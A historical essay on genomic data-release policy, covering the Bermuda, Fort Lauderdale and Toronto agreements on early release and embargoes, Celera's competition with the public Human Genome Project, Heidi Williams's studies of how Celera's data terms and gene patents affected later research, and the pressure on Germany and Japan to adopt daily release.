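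If he goes ahead alone, the centre can complain to the journal. The editor may ask him to wait, or may agree with Cozzarelli and publish. If the editor publishes, the centre has no further remedy and must keep posting its data. It can still submit its own article, because neither the database entries nor the Project Description counts as one, but editors may be less interested in a second description of the same chromosome.

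The 2000 policy would have treated the deafness researcher the same way. The computational biologist would probably have broken a written condition if he had used reads that carried the institute's statement, since analyzing a whole chromosome would presumably have counted as large-scale.

### Toronto: announced plans and a time limit

By 2009 many more laboratories could produce huge amounts of data, and many biologists outside the large sequencing centres did not know the details of the earlier agreements. Genome Canada and other funders held a workshop in Toronto that May. The participants recommended extending early release to other kinds of large reference data, including data on proteins, small molecules in cells and groups of patients. They said funders should require early release for large projects whose data would be widely useful and whose scientific community supported it, but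 that a team testing its own hypothesis could wait until it published.

The Toronto statement also defined the producers' claim more precisely. Under it, producers should describe their data and planned analyses as early as possible in a document that others could cite, ideally a peer-reviewed "marker paper". Any protected period for them to publish first should cover only "global" analyses, those of the data set as a whole, and should ideally end within a year. Outsiders whose work did not overlap with the announced plans could publish at any time, as long as they cited the source. Those whose work did overlap should talk to the producers and try to agree on a schedule. The participants accepted that someone would occasionally publish an overlapping analysis anyway, and considered this a small risk compared with the benefits.

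The group sequencing the pig genome soon put this into practice. It had presented its plans at a conference in November 2009, and its marker paper, *Pig genome sequence*, set out how the group would analyse the sequence and publish the results.

In the chromosome example, a marker paper would give the centre a stronger claim against the computational biologist, though ideally for no more than a year. The agreement still had no penalty for ignoring that claim.

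### Did the producers get their credit?

A centre that withheld its data could lose its funding, while a user who ignored the centre's plans risked little more than disapproval or a rejected article. Some institutions have added their own pressure. In its *Data sharing policy*, the Wellcome Sanger Institute says it expects researchers to honour agreements in line with Fort Lauderdale, and it refuses collaborations that do not follow the policy. This matters to researchers who hope to work with the institute, but much less to those who only download its data.

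The Human Genome Project itself did fairly well, since it still published the main account of its work after releasing its data. By the time its article on the draft sequence appeared in *Nature* in 2001, scientists had already used the data to publish new information on 30 disease genes.

The people who met in Toronto similarly concluded from their own projects that, although outsiders had published many articles based on data released early, these had rarely affected the producers' later articles. Sogin also said that the vast majority of visitors to his site had respected his policy. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from people's experience rather than a count of who complied. We also learn little from it about junior scientists, who may suffer more from losing a single article than the director of a large centre would.

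In *Open science and community norms*, Joly, Dove and colleagues (2012) examined the written policies of 53 genomics projects and found that 87% had rules on publication and acknowledgement. A quarter had a publication embargo, a period in which others could use the data but could not publish some or all of their analyses. In 2006, an American project on the genetics of common diseases set the first embargo with a fixed limit, which was nine months. Later limits were often between nine months and a year. The survey did not examine what users did in practice, and Joly and colleagues wrote that more evidence was needed to judge how well embargoes worked.

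Some editors have acted differently from Cozzarelli. The Vertebrate Genomes Project (2024), which aims to sequence all of the roughly 70,000 living vertebrate species, states that journals such as *Nature* and *Science* have enforced its embargo. A data producer's protection may therefore depend on which journal the outsider submits to, as Rowen and colleagues feared in 2000.

### A short embargo or none

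One argument for an embargo is that it gives scientists an incentive to share data early. The Wellcome Sanger Institute states in its policy that rapid sharing is sustainable only if everyone involved gets scientific credit. An embargo also does less harm than withholding the data, because other scientists can start work immediately and only have to delay publishing. Joly and colleagues thought that a publicly funded project could seldom justify withholding data just to protect its producers. They made an exception for cases such as MalariaGEN, an international malaria project that kept new data private for nine months. Many of its researchers worked in developing countries, and the project worried that better-equipped teams in rich countries would publish first.

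In *Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data* (2019), by contrast, Amann, Baichoo and colleagues argued that the Fort Lauderdale terms were contradictory because they promised unrestricted use but also recognised the producers' interest in publishing. Some scientists had used this ambiguity to demand that others ask permission to use public data, and a few wanted to keep control even after publishing their own article.

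Amann and colleagues also thought the rules no longer suited the science. Public databases held hundreds of thousands of data sets, a single study might use thousands of them, and users had no comprehensive automatic way to find out which ones the producers had already published. They wanted anyone to be able to publish on public data at once, with exceptions for sensitive human data. Producers would get credit through permanent identifiers, which let others track the use of a data set, and universities would create separate routes to promotion for people who generate data. They wrote that expecting every producer to be the analyst as well was like requiring a screenwriter to direct the film. A reply in *Science*, *Consent insufficient for data release* (2019), objected that institutions still have a duty to weigh the pros and cons before making data public, which is a separate matter from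 who may publish afterwards.

This plan's weakness is that it depends on universities changing how they reward people. If a hiring committee still counts only articles, a permanent identifier will do little for a young scientist who has lost an article. But embargoes have serious practical problems, especially when data arrive continuously. Joly and colleagues asked whether the clock should restart with each new batch. The International Cancer Genome Consortium tried to solve this by ending its embargo when a member project published or 12 months after a specified amount of data was released, with a limit of two years. The US National Institutes of Health drafted a policy that would have dropped embargoes, partly because they were so complicated to track, but never adopted it.

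Projects have been shortening or dropping their embargoes. ENCODE, a project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, had dropped its nine-month embargo by 2019. In May 2024 the Vertebrate Genomes Project cut its embargo for new genomes from two years to one, partly because scientists needed the data sooner. During that year, other scientists may publish on up to five genes or gene families in a species. Some affiliated projects, including the Darwin Tree of Life, have no embargo.

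A short embargo on analyses that the data producers have announced seems reasonable for a large project with a clear release date, since it delays only a few articles and protects the ones the producers most need. An embargo makes much less sense for a study that combines thousands of data sets, because nobody could keep track of all the dates and the producers of any one set would lose little without one.

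Producers can get credit with or without an embargo because their work is visible. Anyone can look up a sequence in a public database and see who submitted it, and a reviewer can check whether an article depends on it. Rowen and Hood lost the chance to describe their mouse genes first, but they could still show that the sequence was theirs. That would have been much harder if they'd had to keep it secret.

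## Celera: a private rival that could use the public data

In May 1998 Craig Venter and Perkin-Elmer, the largest American maker of DNA sequencing machines, announced that they would form a company, later named Celera, to sequence the human genome within three years. They expected to spend $200 million to $250 million. The American part of the public project had cost about $1.9 billion by then, though most of that had gone on maps, technology and simpler organisms. The public project was not expected to finish the human sequence until 2005.

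The public project's scientists were about to meet at Cold Spring Harbor in New York. Morgan (2003) recalls in *New Paradigms in Industry* that Venter told the NIH there that it should give up human sequencing and concentrate on the mouse. By chance, the Wellcome Trust was already considering whether to double its grant to the Sanger Centre. Its governors agreed to the increase, and Morgan and Sulston flew to Cold Spring Harbor with the news that the Trust would now pay to sequence a third of the human genome instead of a sixth.

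### Sequencing without a map

The public laboratories first broke the genome into pieces of about 150,000 bases and worked out where each piece belonged. They then cut each piece at random into fragments, read the fragments and reassembled them, a method called shotgun sequencing. Mapping the pieces was slow, but it meant that the computer only had to reassemble about one twenty-thousandth of the genome at a time.

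Celera planned to skip the mapping step and use whole-genome shotgun sequencing. In this method, a laboratory cuts up the entire genome at once, reads enough fragments to cover every stretch several times, and uses a computer to fit tens of millions of reads together. Venter intended to cover the genome ten times.

The main difficulty is that human DNA contains many nearly identical stretches, so a read may seem to fit in several places. Celera dealt with this by reading both ends of fragments whose length it knew. Two reads from opposite ends of a 10,000-base fragment must lie about 10,000 bases apart in the genome, and the computer can use that distance to link the sequences on either side of a repeated stretch.

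Venter's team had sequenced a bacterium this way in 1995, after reviewers rejected its NIH funding application because they thought the method would not work. The human genome was more than a thousand times longer. Maynard Olson predicted that Celera's version would have over 100,000 serious gaps, while Venter expected to cover more than 99.9% of the sequence. Venter also had a new Perkin-Elmer machine that could process about 1,000 samples a day and needed about 15 minutes of an operator's time, compared with about eight hours for the older model.

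Celera combined its own reads with sequence from the public project to produce the human genome it published in February 2001, so the result was not a clean test of the method.

### What Celera meant to sell

Venter explained the business plan to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 17 June 1998. According to the hearing record, *The Human Genome Project* (House Committee on Science, 1998), Celera would put its sequence in the public domain at least every three months, and the complete genome at the end. It would make money by selling drug and biotechnology companies a database that linked the sequence to medical information. Researchers would pay a connection fee to use the database online. Celera would also record millions of places where people's DNA differs, which drug companies could use to choose patients for trials.

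Celera also planned to apply for patents on 100 to 300 genes after working out what they did. Venter said that publishing everything else would make the human genome "unpatentable".

There was some evidence that Venter meant it. A year earlier, his non-profit institute had given up $38 million by ending a partnership with Human Genome Sciences, mainly because he disagreed with the company about releasing data. But Celera's promise was not binding. Olson told the subcommittee that Perkin-Elmer was free to change its position, as a company should be. Francis Collins said he did not doubt Venter's sincerity, but that staff could leave or shareholders could decide against giving the data away. He thought it would be "a rather unstable situation" if much of the sequence existed only in one company's database.

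The public laboratories had far less freedom to change their minds. Under the Bermuda Principles, they posted new sequence for everyone, including Celera. The Department of Energy was also paying laboratories to read the ends of 600,000 large pieces of human DNA, and Venter told the subcommittee that these reads would form a framework for linking Celera's sequence together. Celera could therefore add the public data to its own as it appeared, while the public laboratories would have to wait for Celera's data and accept whatever terms came with it.

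### Daily release as an argument for public money

The subcommittee wanted to know whether the government still needed to sequence the genome. William Haseltine, who ran another genomics company, had just argued in the *New York Times* that it made little sense for the government to decode what he called junk DNA. Collins replied that some of this DNA played a part in diabetes, cancer and osteoporosis.

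He also used the Bermuda Principles to defend the project's budget. Public laboratories released their assemblies within 24 hours, while Celera would release its data every three months, and any delay could lead other scientists to waste effort. He added that a vigorous public project was the best way to ensure that the data would remain accessible.

The point about insurance was much stronger than the one about delay. Three months was half the time the NIH had allowed its own laboratories until 1996, and Collins himself called quarterly release commendable. David Galas, who had once run the Department of Energy's genome programme and now worked in industry, expected other researchers to soon discover any genes that Celera held back, but this would happen only if someone else was still sequencing.

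Venter also opposed cutting the federal budget and asked Congress to increase it. Sulston wrote that Venter would have liked to see the public project shut down and kept hinting that the government was wasting its money. Sulston was not a neutral observer, and the hearing record does not support the charge as he stated it. However, Venter wanted much of the new money to go to the mouse genome and to research on what genes do. If Congress had followed that advice too closely, Celera would have had the human sequence largely to itself.

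The subcommittee's chairman, Ken Calvert, ended the hearing by saying that he doubted very much that Congress would cut the project's funding.

### Five centres and an earlier draft

In February 1999 the leaders of the five largest public centres met in Houston. The centres were the Sanger Centre, Washington University, the Whitehead Institute, Baylor College of Medicine and the Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute. Collins proposed that the centres produce a rough "working draft" of the whole genome in little more than a year.

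Robert Waterston, who joined by telephone, was not convinced. The project had finished about 15% of the genome to a high standard and could reach about half by the end of 2000 if it continued the same way. Sulston sided with Collins, partly because publishing a draft early would keep Celera from patenting the sequence itself. Waterston changed his mind, and by the end of the day Sulston was at the blackboard dividing up the chromosomes.

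The centres announced in March that they would finish the draft by spring 2000, ahead of Celera's target of 2001. The NIH gave three of them $81.6 million for ten months' work: $34.9 million to the Whitehead Institute, $33.3 million to Washington University and $13.4 million to Baylor. The Department of Energy put another $40 million into its own institute. Five smaller American centres that had taken part in the pilot projects got nothing in this round. The new timetable surprised the laboratories outside the United States and Britain.

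The five centres now held a conference call every Friday, in which each reported its output for the week and predicted what it would produce next. The Sanger Centre had to triple its output in less than a year. Like most of the others, it decided to buy the new machines that Celera was using, which Celera's parent company, Perkin-Elmer, sold for $300,000 each.

Perkin-Elmer would therefore profit whichever side won. Its chief executive, Tony White, later said that the launch of Celera had "set off an arms race", and Perkin-Elmer's sequencing business reported more than $1 billion in sales the following year. Olson had warned Congress that such a company might do better by keeping its best tools for itself. He suggested that if someone invented the microscope today, optical companies might compete to sell images instead of microscopes. Perkin-Elmer sold both sequencing machines and data, which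 was fortunate for the public laboratories, although other companies made similar machines.

### Failed talks and a falling share price

The two sides also tried to combine their work. Paul Gilman, Celera's director of public policy, told *Nature* in March 2000 that the company had offered to put its data in GenBank if users agreed to make their results freely accessible and not to use the data to compete with Celera. He said the public project refused because its international agreements did not allow such limits on data.

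The public project had considered its own click-through contract, which would have required anyone downloading its sequence, including Celera, to keep the data open to other users. This might have prevented Celera from using the public data in a closed database, but it would also have ended the unrestricted access that the project had promised since 1996. The public sequence remained free of such conditions.

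On 5 March 2000 the Wellcome Trust published the public project's correspondence with Celera, which in effect ended the negotiations. Nine days later President Bill Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, issued a joint statement praising the public project for releasing its data quickly and urging scientists everywhere to do the same. The statement had apparently been in preparation for months, but it looked like an intervention in the quarrel.

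Celera's shares fell 19% that day and those of Incyte, another genomics company, fell 27%, according to Lewis's *Clinton, Blair Stoke Debate on Gene Data*. Investors seem to have thought the two governments were turning against gene patents. Morgan blames the financial press for spreading this idea and says it was never the intention. The Wellcome Trust thought patents on proteins and treatments derived from the sequence were entirely proper. The stock market soon recovered.

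Under pressure from the White House and senior scientists, the two sides then agreed to a truce. On 26 June 2000 Clinton stood between Venter and Collins to announce "the first survey of the entire human genome" (Emmett, *The Human Genome*), while Blair joined by satellite. The public project had a working draft, and Celera had what it called a first assembly. The two sides promised to publish their scientific papers simultaneously. The Wellcome Trust had asked its people to be cheerful, but Sulston was a little outraged when Blair's speech mentioned Celera and not the Sanger Centre.

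### The terms in *Science*

Scientists who published a paper on a DNA sequence normally had to release the sequence too. *Science* required authors to deposit such data in an appropriate data bank, and *Nature* required them to use GenBank or a database with equally unrestricted access. Celera wanted to publish in *Science* but keep its data on its own website.

*Science* agreed. As Smaglik (2000) reported that December, publicly funded scientists could download up to a million bases without signing a special agreement. Privately funded users had to sign one, promising not to commercialise their results or redistribute the data.

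A megabase is plenty for someone studying a single gene, since half of all human genes are shorter than about 17,000 bases, but it is only about one three-thousandth of the genome. Ewan Birney of the European Bioinformatics Institute, who worked with large data sets and helped write an open letter against the deal, called it "bad for bioinformatics, but palatable for single gene biology".

Other critics worried about the precedent. Harold Varmus, a former NIH director who had advised *Science* on the terms, asked what the journal would do if a university scientist also wanted to publish a result without releasing all the data. Bruce Alberts, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, first supported the deal because it might encourage other companies to share, but later said that the terms for private users looked unworkable. In the Los Angeles Times' *Deal on Publishing Genome Paper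 Criticized*, David Lipman, whose centre ran GenBank, credited two decades of compulsory deposits with much of the progress in genomics.

Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, admitted that it would be better to have all the data in one place, but argued that the alternative was for Celera to show its data only to paying subscribers. This was a reasonable defence of publishing the paper, since scientists who accepted the terms could at least check and use the sequence. It was less persuasive as a defence of the exception, because the exception rewarded Celera for threatening to withhold data that other authors had to deposit. The public project sent its own paper to *Nature*. The two groups announced their papers together on 12 February 2001, after negotiations that Russo, in *Negotiating the Human Genome*, describes as drawn-out.

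Celera kept little of the promise that Venter had made to Congress. As the economist Heidi Williams (2013) understands it in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, a few early subscribers received updates in late 1999 and 2000, but the vast majority of the sequence first came out with the 2001 paper. Anyone could then view the sequence on Celera's website or order a free DVD, provided they agreed not to sell or redistribute the data. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access to the database, while universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. Companies also had to negotiate a licence to turn a discovery into a product.

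### What happened to research on Celera's genes

Williams studied whether these terms discouraged later research. She could test this unusually well because the terms applied to only some genes, and only for a short time. In 2001 Celera had 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced, about 6% of the total. Once the public laboratories sequenced one of these genes, it became free for anyone to use. They sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003.

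For each gene, she counted the scientific papers linking it to a disease or other trait. She recorded whether such a link was known and whether anyone offered a diagnostic test based on the gene by 2009. She then made three comparisons.

The simplest comparison was between Celera's genes and 2,851 others that were also first sequenced in 2001. Between 2001 and 2009, Celera's genes averaged 1.2 papers each, and the others averaged 2.1. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Celera's terms don't explain all of this gap, because the public laboratories had targeted medically important genes early, and the genes left to Celera were less promising on average. When Williams allowed for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap in papers shrank by more than half.

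The second comparison avoided much of this problem by following the same gene over time. Once a gene became free, the number of papers about it rose and stayed higher. A gene had about 0.11 fewer papers a year while Celera's terms applied than it did afterward. The average for all genes was 0.24 papers a year.

For the third, Williams looked only at Celera's genes and compared those that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which group a gene would fall into, so the two groups should have been about equally promising. The genes freed in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers each year as the others. But several years later, scientists were still less likely to have linked them to a trait, as if they had never made up the lost year of research.

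Williams puts the overall reduction in later research and product development at 20 to 30%. Her separate estimates vary more widely. The drop in papers is about 15% of the average in one version of the first comparison and about 45% in the second. But all the estimates show a reduction, and the third comparison is hard to explain unless Celera's terms had some effect.

Williams suggests several reasons why a restriction that everybody expected to end within two years did so much damage. To get a licence, a company with an idea for a test had to describe it to Celera, which developed tests too. Companies also seem to have usually negotiated after they had spent money on research, when they were in a weak position to bargain. Academic scientists could use the data for non-commercial work, but the terms made some of them nervous. One told Williams she was not sure whether she could share Celera's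 data with her own graduate students.

Total research may have fallen by less than the study's 20 to 30%, or not at all, because some researchers may have worked on other genes instead. Williams also did not try to judge whether the world would have been better off without Celera. Many observers credit the company with speeding up the public project, and getting the whole genome sooner may have been worth more than the lost research on 6% of the genes. She suggests that a lump-sum payment might have worked better than the restrictions, since a government or charity could have bought out Celera's rights and made the genes free at once.

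### Why gene patents had a different effect

Six years later, Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications with later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before they were patented, which would have biased a simple comparison. After accounting for this in two ways, Sampat and Williams found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later innovation.

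The two results are compatible because patents and Celera's contracts restrict different things. An inventor has to publish an invention to patent it, so other scientists can download a patented gene's sequence from a public database and start work without asking anyone, even if they might need a licence to sell a product later. Celera's customers had to accept a contract before they could use the data, and they could not pass the data on. These terms affected research from the start, including research that might never have led to a product.

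Some of the effect that Williams measured may have come from uncertainty about patents rather than from Celera's contracts, because Celera was applying for patents on its genes while the contracts were in force, and researchers could not know how many it would get. An average can also hide individual patents that did real harm. Still, the two studies suggest that a rule about who may use the data matters more to later research than a rule about who may own an invention based on it.

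Celera said from the beginning that it would seek patents on a few hundred genes at most, out of the 60,000 to 80,000 that scientists then thought existed. According to Williams, it applied for patents on genes in its database, but the patent office did not grant most of the applications. Between 2001 and 2003, the company relied mainly on contracts. This history does not fit well with the popular story that Celera tried to patent the human genome and the public scientists stopped it.

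Government and academic institutions also sought patents. The NIH had tried to patent the gene fragments that Venter found while he worked there. In March 2000 Alberts and Aaron Klug, the president of Britain's Royal Society, criticised "university and commercial interests" for trying to patent sequences whose function they did not fully understand. Collins told Congress in 1998 that he knew of no public sequencing centre that was filing for patents, but he could not forbid it under the Bayh-Dole Act.

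### Giving away the same product

The public project survived because it could sequence the same genome as Celera and give the data away. Celera could not stop it from getting human DNA, Perkin-Elmer was willing to sell it machines, and the Wellcome Trust and the US government were willing to pay. By 2003 the public laboratories had sequenced every gene in Celera's 2001 draft, so anyone who wanted those genes could get them without accepting Celera's terms.

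Venter said Amgen, Novartis and Pharmacia Upjohn had signed up with Celera even though they knew the data would be public within two years, because "they didn't want to wait for it." Celera could charge for early access and a convenient database, but it could not charge for the sequence itself for long.

Something similar happened with data on the differences between people's DNA, which Celera had also hoped to sell. The most common kind of difference is a change in a single base, known as a SNP. Glaxo, a British drug company, estimated that mapping 150,000 SNPs would cost it $250 million. Instead, a group of large drug companies joined with the Wellcome Trust, IBM and Motorola to pay for a shared map. According to Morgan, they mapped 1.25 million SNPs for $44 million and made them all public. One reason for publishing was that sharing the data only among themselves might have broken American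 antitrust law.

The group released its data to members and the public at the same time, about every three months, the same interval that Collins had criticised in Celera's plan. The delay gave the group time to check the data and to file patent applications whose only purpose was to stop anyone else from owning the SNPs. Few users had reason to object, since they could see the data for free and use it however they liked.

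All this depended on having a second supplier of the genome sequence. Scientists who need access to one company's AI model cannot produce that model themselves if the company refuses. A second supplier was not guaranteed even for the genome. Morgan has wondered whether scientists around the world would have the sequence today if the Wellcome Trust had not become fairly rich by 1998.

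## Germany, Japan, France and China: the conditions of membership

Governments that wanted to join the public project had to follow the Bermuda Principles, unlike Celera, which never belonged to it. Several of these governments had policies that conflicted with daily release. In the statement that Oak Ridge National Laboratory keeps online, the 1996 delegates noted that some centres might have difficulty "because of legal constraints", but urged funders to support the principles anyway. Most of the conflicts arose because governments expected publicly funded research to produce patents and products for their own industries.

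### Germany's offer to its drug companies

Germany came late to human genome research. Geneticists had helped to justify forced sterilisation and mass murder under the Nazis, and many Germans still distrusted the subject decades later. The Max Planck Society, which runs many of the country's leading research institutes, voted several times against returning to human genetics, most recently in 1980. *Late to the Party* (von Suffrin, 2023) documents these votes from the society's archives. Some opponents were violent. Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker, a molecular biologist in Munich, reported bomb threats and attacks on his laboratory, and he spent a while under police protection after terrorists put him on a death list. An early government programme left the word "genome" out of its title and referred to "biological blueprints" instead.

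The research ministry launched the German Human Genome Project in 1995 with DM17.5 million a year for the first four years. Officials thought practical aims would win political support more easily, so they emphasised medically important genes and new products for German companies. The minister, Jürgen Rüttgers, wanted Germany to become Europe's leading country for biotechnology.

After critics complained that industry was contributing nothing, the ministry invited eight companies, including Bayer, BASF, Hoechst and Schering, to form an association. Under early plans, companies would have provided about DM30 million a year. Each ended up paying DM150,000, for a total of DM1.2 million. The money went to an agency that helped scientists patent and license their results, and the companies funded no sequencing.

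In return, the companies in the association got to see the data before the public did. Laboratories in the German programme had to deposit their results, including DNA sequence, in a central database in Berlin. The laboratory that produced the data could ask for up to six months of confidentiality. For the next three months, only the companies could read the data, and they could use that time to negotiate licences or joint projects with the scientists. Then the data became public. Sequence could therefore stay out of public view for nine months, while the Bermuda Principles called for release within about a day.

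The ministry later told Maxson Jones and colleagues that it had considered its scheme in line with the periods scientists were then discussing. This is believable, since the American funders still allowed their own laboratories six months when Germany drew up its plan. A genetics centre in Paris had also kept its collaborators' data in a private database for up to a year.

Some German scientists objected before the first Bermuda meeting. In December 1995 the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg argued that three months of privileged access for companies was too long, that companies should pay for it, and that any company should be able to join, whatever its size or nationality. Christoph Schneider of the German Research Foundation, which funds university research, warned that scientists might see the patent agency as a prospector working for industry. The Max Planck Society was more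 welcoming and would accept privileged access as long as it did not conflict with the society's rules for basic research.

### The letter of 21 March 1997

Ursula Hurtenbach, a ministry official, presented the scheme at the second Bermuda meeting, which ended on 1 March 1997. Delegates feared that other countries would copy it. They also thought that laboratories abroad might waste money by sequencing the German regions again rather than waiting for the data. One delegate wanted to lobby to put the issue on the agenda of the next G7 summit.

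Three weeks later Francis Collins and Aristides Patrinos, who ran the genome programmes of the NIH and the Department of Energy, wrote to Frank Laplace, the administrator of the German programme. They repeated the fairness argument for rapid release and applied it to companies. They were enthusiastic about drug companies using the sequence to develop treatments, but they did not want selected groups to gain an advantage "simply by virtue of having privileged access to the data". The National Human Genome Research Institute released the letter in 2012 after a freedom of information request.

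They also worried about politics at home. They wrote that American support for the project depended on the assumption that everyone would get access to the sequence at the same time. If German companies got a head start, people in the United States might call for similar protection of American data. Elbert Branscomb of the Department of Energy later recalled that some American politicians would support the Bermuda Principles only if other governments followed them.

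At the meeting, someone had argued that Germany could take part only if its industry had privileged access. Collins and Patrinos replied that a programme with such restrictions was "by definition" not participating in the Human Genome Project as the rest of the world practised it. They implied, without saying so outright, that they would exclude Germany, and Laplace almost certainly understood this.

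André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing consortium from his laboratory in Jena, had once worked in John Sulston's laboratory and already supported daily release. He defended it on German radio and television, and warned in *Nature* that German scientists and companies were likely to lose access to 90% of the sequence that international centres produced.

He was probably wrong about that, because the sequence was in public databases and nobody could easily have closed them to Germans alone. Exclusion could still have hurt German laboratories. *Nature* reported a threat to withhold biological materials they needed, and the project could have stopped reserving regions of the genome for them, leaving larger centres free to sequence those regions. Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust said that if laboratories refused to cooperate, the big centres "would just roll over them".

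Rosenthal threatened to refuse a grant of nearly DM20 million (about $12 million) unless he could publish his data on the internet immediately. The ministry had approved the grant for him to sequence 40 million bases of chromosomes 21 and X. He was willing to work with industry, and had just arranged with Schering to spend half his time directing an industry-funded institute, but he thought the companies in the association were paying too little for the privileges they wanted.

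According to von Suffrin, the companies were at first baffled and then stubborn. A director at Boehringer Ingelheim argued that the scheme already complied with the Bermuda Principles because they called for release as fast as possible. The published wording was loose enough to make this arguable, but the delegates plainly had not intended to allow a private reading period for eight companies.

The ministry informally suspended the companies' privilege in March 1997. It called a meeting in Bonn for 26 May and invited the main American and British participants, but none came. By the third Bermuda meeting, in 1998, it had formally exempted the sequencing consortium from the scheme, and the delegates applauded. According to von Suffrin, the ministry granted the exemption during the 1997 meeting, but Collins and Patrinos were still asking for it three weeks later. The exemption covered three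 of the programme's 60 grants. The other German laboratories stayed under the old scheme until 2004.

In 2013 the ministry told Maxson Jones and colleagues that it could not trace any patents directly to the privileged access. This is weak evidence about what such a scheme might achieve, because for DNA sequence it had hardly started before the ministry suspended it. The companies' association reported that since 1997 its patent agency had supported patent applications on several hundred new genes and a number of new techniques. Some of these may have come from laboratories still under the old scheme, but German researchers could apparently find plenty to patent without giving companies privileged access to raw sequence.

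### Why early release cost Germany more

The German companies had a genuine grievance about patent law. In the United States, people could apply for a patent up to a year after an invention became public, but many other countries had no such grace period. *Nature* reported in 1997 that European laws ruled out a patent on any gene whose sequence had already been published.

Suppose Rosenthal's laboratory posts a stretch of chromosome 21 on the first of June. In October, a company discovers that a gene in this stretch makes a protein that a drug could block. The company has until the following June to apply for an American patent on the gene. In Germany, it has been too late since the sequence went online. To get a German patent, someone would have had to find the gene, work out what it did and file before the laboratory's nightly release.

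The same patent rules applied to companies of any nationality. A German company could apply for an American patent during the grace period, and an American company had the same problem in Europe. But companies tend to care a great deal about their home market, and the German ministry had justified its programme by promising products from German industry. The American government could release data every day and still expect American patents on genes whose function someone had worked out, but it was harder for Germany to do both.

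The three months of privileged access were a rough substitute for the missing grace period. They gave companies time to study a sequence before it became public, because the law gave them none afterwards. However, anyone who could read the public database could use the American grace period, while only members of one association got the German head start.

A grace period in European patent law would have removed much of the conflict. HUGO, the international organisation of genome scientists, called for one in 1997 without success. Joseph Straus, the patent expert the ministry had chosen to chair the Bonn meeting, feared that German companies would move to the United States if they lost their privileged access.

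Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that, outside the United States, daily release endangered even patents on genuinely new discoveries, which many Bermuda delegates had wanted to encourage.

### Japan's review of finished sequence

Japan's Science and Technology Agency began funding human sequencing in 1995. Four groups did the work, one led by Yoshiyuki Sakaki and Masahira Hattori at the University of Tokyo and the others at Keio University, Tokai University and the Japanese Foundation for Cancer Research. The agency had no firm rule about unfinished sequence. The groups had to send finished sequence to JST, a government body that checked it before releasing it to the public.

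In 1997 the laboratories had six months to report a finished sequence, and JST took about three months to check it, so the public might wait nine months. By 1998 the laboratories had three months to report, so the longest wait fell to six months.

JST said it was checking the quality of the data. Some foreign scientists suspected it was looking for genes to patent, and a speaker at the 1998 Bermuda meeting complained that they still did not know what JST did with the sequence. Japan was changing its laws around this time so that university researchers could own inventions made with public money, as American researchers could under the Bayh-Dole Act. That made the suspicion reasonable, but there is no firm evidence that JST was seeking patents.

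The Japanese delegates could not settle the matter themselves. Fumihiko Kikuchi had to consult the government after the first Bermuda meeting. When the 1998 meeting extended daily release to mouse DNA, Sakaki was surprised. He seems to have agreed with the idea but recalled that accepting it "was beyond my responsibility".

In a *warning letter to Kenichi Matsubara of Japan* dated 9 March, Collins, Patrinos and Morgan (1998) complained that only Sakaki's group seemed to be releasing unfinished sequence quickly, and that JST was reviewing finished sequence for an "undefined period". They had tried and failed to find out why. They warned that if Japan continued this way, the consequences for international cooperation and good will "might well be significant".

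Some of this criticism was unfair. The report of the 1997 meeting had listed JST's review as three months long, and Hattori later recalled that Keio University had been releasing its unfinished data too. Matsubara, a senior genome scientist at Osaka University, did not lead any of the four sequencing groups. But the main complaint was sound, because finished sequence could still remain private for half a year.

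Matsubara had had a similar experience in 1989, when he visited the United States. James Watson, who then ran the NIH's genome programme, refused to visit Japan in return because he thought its government was spending too little on genome research. Watson threatened to make it hard for Japan to get access to databases and research materials.

The letter to Matsubara contained no such explicit threat, and Japan never adopted a written policy of daily release. Instead, the Science and Technology Agency and the research institute RIKEN set up a new sequencing programme. Sakaki took charge of it in October 1998 and followed the Bermuda Principles for both finished and unfinished sequence. The Tokai University and cancer foundation groups completed their existing grants under the old rules.

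Sakaki called the arrangement a "non-written agreement". The agency allowed his group to release data as a member of the international consortium, and he did not feel able to ask for this in writing. The agency therefore avoided reversing its policy in public, but Sakaki had little protection if officials changed their minds.

### France and China

France planned its national sequencing centre, Genoscope, while the Bermuda rules were taking shape. Jean-Marc Egly, who was drafting the plan, first recommended spreading the work over several centres. After attending the 1996 meeting at the suggestion of Jean Weissenbach, an experienced gene mapper, he recommended a single centre instead. Weissenbach became its head.

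The French research ministry wanted patents from the biomedical research it funded, and in June 1997 Genoscope had still not decided whether to give French companies privileged access to its data. Weissenbach had watched the quarrel over the German scheme and feared the same reaction. Genoscope eventually released data daily when its own staff did the sequencing, which included parts of human chromosomes 3 and 14, but it did not require daily release when it worked with other French laboratories.

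Sulston and the Sanger Centre pressed Weissenbach to apply the rule to these joint projects too. He replied that Genoscope lacked the Sanger Centre's power to dictate terms to its partners. In 1998 none of the joint projects involved human DNA, so the gap did little harm to the human sequence. Weissenbach never received a warning letter. He recalled that daily release was not a formal policy even for Genoscope's own work: "I think it was easier to just follow the rules."

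China joined in 1999, when the daily release rule was already established and the project was racing Celera. It had to agree to the terms before it could start, and so did the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Ministry of Science and Technology, which paid for the work.

### A fair rule or the funders' rule?

The argument for treating everyone alike was strong. German companies could read American and British sequence the day after a machine produced it. Under the ministry's scheme, they would also have had German sequence to themselves for three months. Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from what others contribute while holding back one's own share. If every government had done the same, each country's companies would have had a short head start on a small part of the genome, and everyone would have waited longer for the rest.

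The two main funders also accepted limits on their own side, giving American and British companies no private reading period even though their countries produced most of the data. Americans came under pressure too. Patrinos was sceptical of nightly release but co-signed both warning letters. He recalled that if the Department of Energy had protested, the NIH "could have very easily ignored us".

The rule looked rather different in Germany and Japan. British and American scientists had drafted it, and Hattori had the impression that most British and American delegates knew roughly what was coming in 1996, while he did not. At least one NIH official was as surprised as he was. Morgan had everybody stand and sing "God Save the Queen" during that first meeting, according to the geneticist David Cox.

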